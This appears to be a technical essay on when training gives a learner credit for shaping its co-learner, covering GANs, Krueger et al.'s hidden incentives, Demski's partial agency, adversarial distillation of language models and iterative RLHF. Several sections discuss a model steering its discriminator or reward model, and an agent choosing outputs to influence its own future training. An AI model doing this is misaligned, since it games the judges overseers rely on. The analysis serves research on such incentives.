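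Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not show how much one network disturbs the other, so even a generator with the higher rate may disturb the discriminator only slightly. This is reasonable, but it means learning rates cannot identify the leader. A more informative measure would be how much the discriminator could still improve against the current generator each time the generator moves. If it could barely improve, the discriminator has caught up and is acting as the follower.

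## Having influence over a co-learner and being trained to use it

A learner could achieve the gains calculated so far by influencing its co-learner, but training may never push it to do so. A learner has a channel of influence if its outputs change what its co-learner learns. It has an incentive to use that channel only if its training favours some outputs because of the changes they cause.

In both plain and unrolled GANs, the generator influences the discriminator, because the discriminator trains on the generator's samples. Only the unrolled loss trains the generator to use this influence, through the shaping term, which accounts for the generator's effect on the discriminator's next update. Plain training is myopic because its loss leaves out that effect.

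Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, offer more exact terms. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the earlier three-parameter GAN with the non-saturating loss, the generator could lower its loss after the discriminator's next step by moving off the data. That incentive is present under both kinds of training, but it is hidden under plain training and revealed under unrolling.

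### The argument that plain training creates no pressure to shape

The argument has three premises.

1. A learner's outputs influence what its co-learner learns.
2. Gradient training strengthens only what the update credits.
3. A stop-gradient around the co-learner's update withholds credit for the influence.

If all three hold, plain training does not push a learner to shape its co-learner, however much influence it has.

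Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, makes this argument for supervised learning, without discussing GANs. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. The gradient on the earlier question penalises the worse answer. The gradient on the later question strengthens whatever produced the good answer, which need not be the part of the network that made the question easy. Demski uses the word "parasites" for parts that benefit from the easier question without being penalised for the worse answer. They share the reward, so the manipulative part may gain less than it lost. The result is what Demski calls partial agency, in which a system optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others.

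Demski acknowledges an exception to this: the same part of the network might both make the question easy and answer it. A generator comes close to this case, because the weights that produced the discriminator's training samples in one round also produce the samples in the next.

The three-parameter GAN shows why that is not enough. After one discriminator step, a generator at ½ has a lower loss than one that matches the data at 1. But gradient descent updates the generator based on how a small move would change the loss with the discriminator fixed, not on how low the loss is. The discriminator now gives higher scores further to the right, so the next update pushes the generator back towards the data (own calculation).

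The first premise holds in a GAN, where each learner's outputs influence the other, but it fails when the judge has stopped learning. A learner can benefit from its influence even when training gives it no credit for that influence. The mode-hopping generator of the previous section gained from the discriminator's lag, although each of its moves was only a best reply to the current scores, so such a gain is not evidence that training has taught a learner to shape its co-learner.

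Hiding an incentive also doesn't prevent the behaviour. When the discriminator in the three-parameter GAN is flat, every position of the generator has the same current loss, so plain training doesn't push the generator off the data or hold it there. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that a system without an incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally.

### When sampled scores carry the credit

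Whether the third premise holds depends on how a program estimates the gradient. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) studies a system that forecasts the probability of an event that the forecast itself affects. If the system forecasts p, the event has probability f(p). An accurate forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

If a forecast p makes an event happen with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the accurate forecast is 0.4, and the average squared error between forecast and outcome is 0.24. A forecast of 0 is wrong, because the event then happens 20% of the time, but its average squared error is only 0.20 (own calculation). The lower forecast makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict.

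Treutlein and Hudson show that training can lead to the accurate forecast if the training program observes the outcome and differentiates the error while holding the outcome fixed, which amounts to a stop-gradient. A policy gradient instead samples varied forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely, for whatever reason they scored well. It therefore reinforces forecasts for their effect on the event, and training moves towards 0. Both methods use the same forecasts and outcomes, and neither needs to differentiate through the world.

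Reinforcement learning can therefore restore the missing credit without an unrolled simulation, but only if an output influences the judge before the judge returns the score used in the update. Otherwise, the score doesn't reflect that influence, so the policy gradient can't reinforce it.

### Selection by later results

The second premise describes gradient steps, but people and programs also choose between runs, settings and checkpoints. Krueger and colleagues tested this with two small tasks in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now.

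In the supervised task, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the first number's entire variance from the error at the next step (own calculation).

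The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. The learner's objective includes only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect.

Ordinary gradient learners almost always behaved as intended on both tasks. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners' own updates remained myopic, but large populations often sacrificed present performance for later gains. More frequent selection made this more common.

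Selection over several steps counts benefits that arrive after the action. Selection on a single step can have a similar effect, because a learner that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated and so starts the next step in a better position than one that tends to defect. Selection therefore favours learners whose past behaviour improved their own circumstances.

The same can happen in GANs. Suppose someone trains several pairs and keeps the generator with the lowest loss. Each generator's loss is measured against the discriminator it helped to train. In the three-parameter GAN, after one discriminator step, the generator at ½ has a loss of 0.633, while the one on the data has a loss of 0.693. Selecting by loss therefore keeps the generator with the worse samples, even though no gradient has passed through the discriminator's update.

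As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner gets the benefits of an investment. If the two generators swap discriminators before the comparison, the generator whose samples lie on the data has a loss of 0.576 and the other has a loss of 0.693, so selection now keeps the one with better samples (own calculation).

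Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels on both small tasks, although ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation, in which a program recommended news articles and each recommendation changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. In that simulation, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, it shows that selection can amplify such an effect but does not measure the size of the effect on real platforms.

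Whether selection favours shaping depends largely on the measure used. People usually choose GANs by the quality and variety of their samples, which favours shaping only if it improves the samples. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Foerster and colleagues, however, a naive learner would earn more by switching to LOLA, whether the other player was naive or used LOLA. Choosing between the two update rules by the learner's own reward would therefore favour LOLA, the one that shapes.

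A myopic objective can also fail without any outer selection. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. They set it to ignore all future rewards, but in three of five runs on the prisoner's dilemma, it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The learner had mostly observed cooperation just after cooperating and defection just after defecting, so its estimate for each action included the effect of the previous one. The estimates therefore partly compared steady cooperation, worth 0 per step, with steady defection, worth −½.

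### What a generator lacks

A GAN generator fits the myopia argument well partly because it has no memory of earlier rounds, no input that describes the discriminator and no model of its own training. Any systematic shaping of the discriminator must come from the process that sets the generator's weights, so controlling credit assignment and selection is enough to control nearly all of it.

An agent with memory and a model of its training might influence its judge in another way. It could work out that its current outputs will become training data, and choose them for their later effect if that effect serves its goal. This could happen even if no update had ever rewarded that particular behaviour, as long as training had produced an agent that plans towards such a goal.

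Demski allows for this case, using the term "inner optimisers" for trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. The parasite argument is weaker here, because one coherent structure both makes the plan and benefits from it, and few other parts of the network have enough information to exploit it. Such a network could also answer myopically throughout training and still have less myopic values. Treutlein and Hudson similarly caution that even with the right incentives on every training example, a model may pursue a different objective on new ones.

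Myopic training discourages such an agent from steering the judge when doing so lowers its immediate score, because the update makes those outputs less likely. But it doesn't discourage outputs that steer the judge without lowering the immediate score, and an agent that understands its situation may be good at finding them. GAN experiments provide no evidence on how often training produces agents of this kind.

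### Language models that train their own judges

Some recent methods for training language models use the same arrangement as a GAN, with a judge that keeps learning from the outputs it scores. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a student model to imitate a teacher whose answers are available but whose internal probabilities are not.

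The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score. Both networks first train on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. The discriminator then learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, using the same relativistic loss as R3GAN. The student samples several answers to each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes those with above-average scores more likely.

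The teacher was GPT-5-Chat. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on held-out chat prompts. A rating of 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own reference answers, and the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
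| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator needs to keep learning. They trained a discriminator on a fixed student, froze it and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no exploitation of this kind over thousands of steps. Here the student's influence on the discriminator worked against it, because any habit it overused gave the discriminator examples of how the student writes.

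GAD does not credit the student for this influence. In each round, the current discriminator scores the student's answers, the student updates, and then the discriminator trains on those answers. An answer therefore can't affect its own score through the discriminator's learning. The policy gradient treats the discriminator as fixed, which makes the student a naive learner, like the generator in a plain GAN.

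If training credited the student for its influence on the discriminator, the student could gain without writing better answers. The discriminator's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it could raise every score by the same amount without changing its loss. That rise would improve the student's stated objective, which is its own raw score. However, GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it would cancel any rise that they all share (own calculation).

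Ye and colleagues also used some outer selection. They saved the student every 50 steps, or about 48 times in a run of 2,400 steps (own calculation), and chose the version with the highest GPT-4o rating among those with answers of acceptable length. This could favour a student that happened to steer its discriminator in a useful direction. But the selection took place after training and used an evaluator that did not learn from the student, so it creates much less pressure than population-based training that selects on the discriminator's score would.

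### Old answers and the order of updates

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers may forget the faults of earlier ones, as GAN discriminators do. To counter this, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of 4,096 recent ones (*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). The student still learns only from its latest answers.

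They compared this with GAD on two students, using three judging models and four sets of prompts. The pool improved the average rating by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judging model, and it scored higher in all 24 individual comparisons. These comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and students, and each student had only three paired training runs. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers also varied less and fell below chance once instead of six times.

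The pool weakens the student's immediate influence on its judge. Ma and colleagues show that the ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of giving it divided by its frequency among the negative examples. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B otherwise, while the student moves from an even split to giving A only 20% of the time. If all the negative examples are fresh answers from the student, the ideal gap between the scores of A and B grows from 1.39 to 2.77. If half of them come from a pool that still has an even split, the gap grows only to 2.01 (own calculation, extending their example). The student's influence also lasts longer, because its old answers stay in the pool for a while.

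Unlike the published GAD procedure, their algorithm trains the discriminator first, partly on the student's fresh answers, and then uses it to score those same answers for the student's update. The update therefore anticipates the discriminator's response, because the scores come from a discriminator that has already trained on the answers. It also gives the student a little credit for shaping the discriminator. If training on an answer lowered that answer's own score, the policy gradient makes the answer less likely.

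The update leaves out how training on one answer changed the scores of all the others, which is most of the shaping term. In a batch of n answers, each answer gets credit for its effect on only one score. When many answers are alike, it therefore gets only about 1/n of the full credit (own calculation). This leak cannot easily explain the benefit of the pool, since the comparison method is the same algorithm without stored answers. But it shows that a small change in the order of operations can partly undo an implicit stop-gradient.

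### Giving the policy credit on purpose

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of outputs, and a policy, such as a language model, then trains to earn high scores from it. Iterative versions retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes this as a game with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's, J the policy's objective and φ∗(θ) the reward model that results from training on the policy's outputs. The leader maximises J(θ, φ∗(θ)), and its gradient is

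∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ∗/dθ)

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains the result of another. The second term credits the policy for steering its future reward model. In a zero-sum GAN, the corresponding term vanishes once the discriminator reaches its optimum. Here it generally remains, because the reward model is trained to fit people's judgements, not to minimise the policy's reward.

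The paper argues that iterative RLHF approximates this game if the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. The reward model is then a good follower, but the policy leads only if its update includes the second term or an estimate of it. A policy that treats each new reward model as fixed is a slow naive learner, like the first firm in the earlier example when it adjusted slowly but ignored the second firm's response.

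Related bilevel methods assign the credit differently. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) puts the reward model's parameters in the outer problem and the policy's in the inner one, so the reward model gets credit for how it changes the policy. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) applies the bilevel approach to actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how well the actor will do. It lists unrolling as one way to differentiate through the inner learner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps a sequential game but works directly with preferences between pairs of answers instead of a numerical reward model.

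Training a policy to account for how its answers change the reward model can help it serve people better. Suppose a policy writes answers of length x, and people rate them at 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. The reward model can only predict φx, so it can score longer answers higher or shorter answers higher, but it can't score an intermediate length highest. Each retraining fits the rating of the current answers exactly, which gives φ = 2 − x. A policy that ignores the retraining keeps writing longer answers while φ is positive, and stops at x = 2, where people rate the answers at 0. A policy that takes the retraining into account maximises (2 − x)x, which is people's actual rating, and stops at x = 1 (own calculation).

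The credit helps here because the retrained model rates the policy's own answers correctly, so the policy can raise its score only by writing answers that people like more. In the three-parameter GAN, the discriminator overrated the generator's sample after its step, and the same kind of credit rewarded the generator for producing worse samples.
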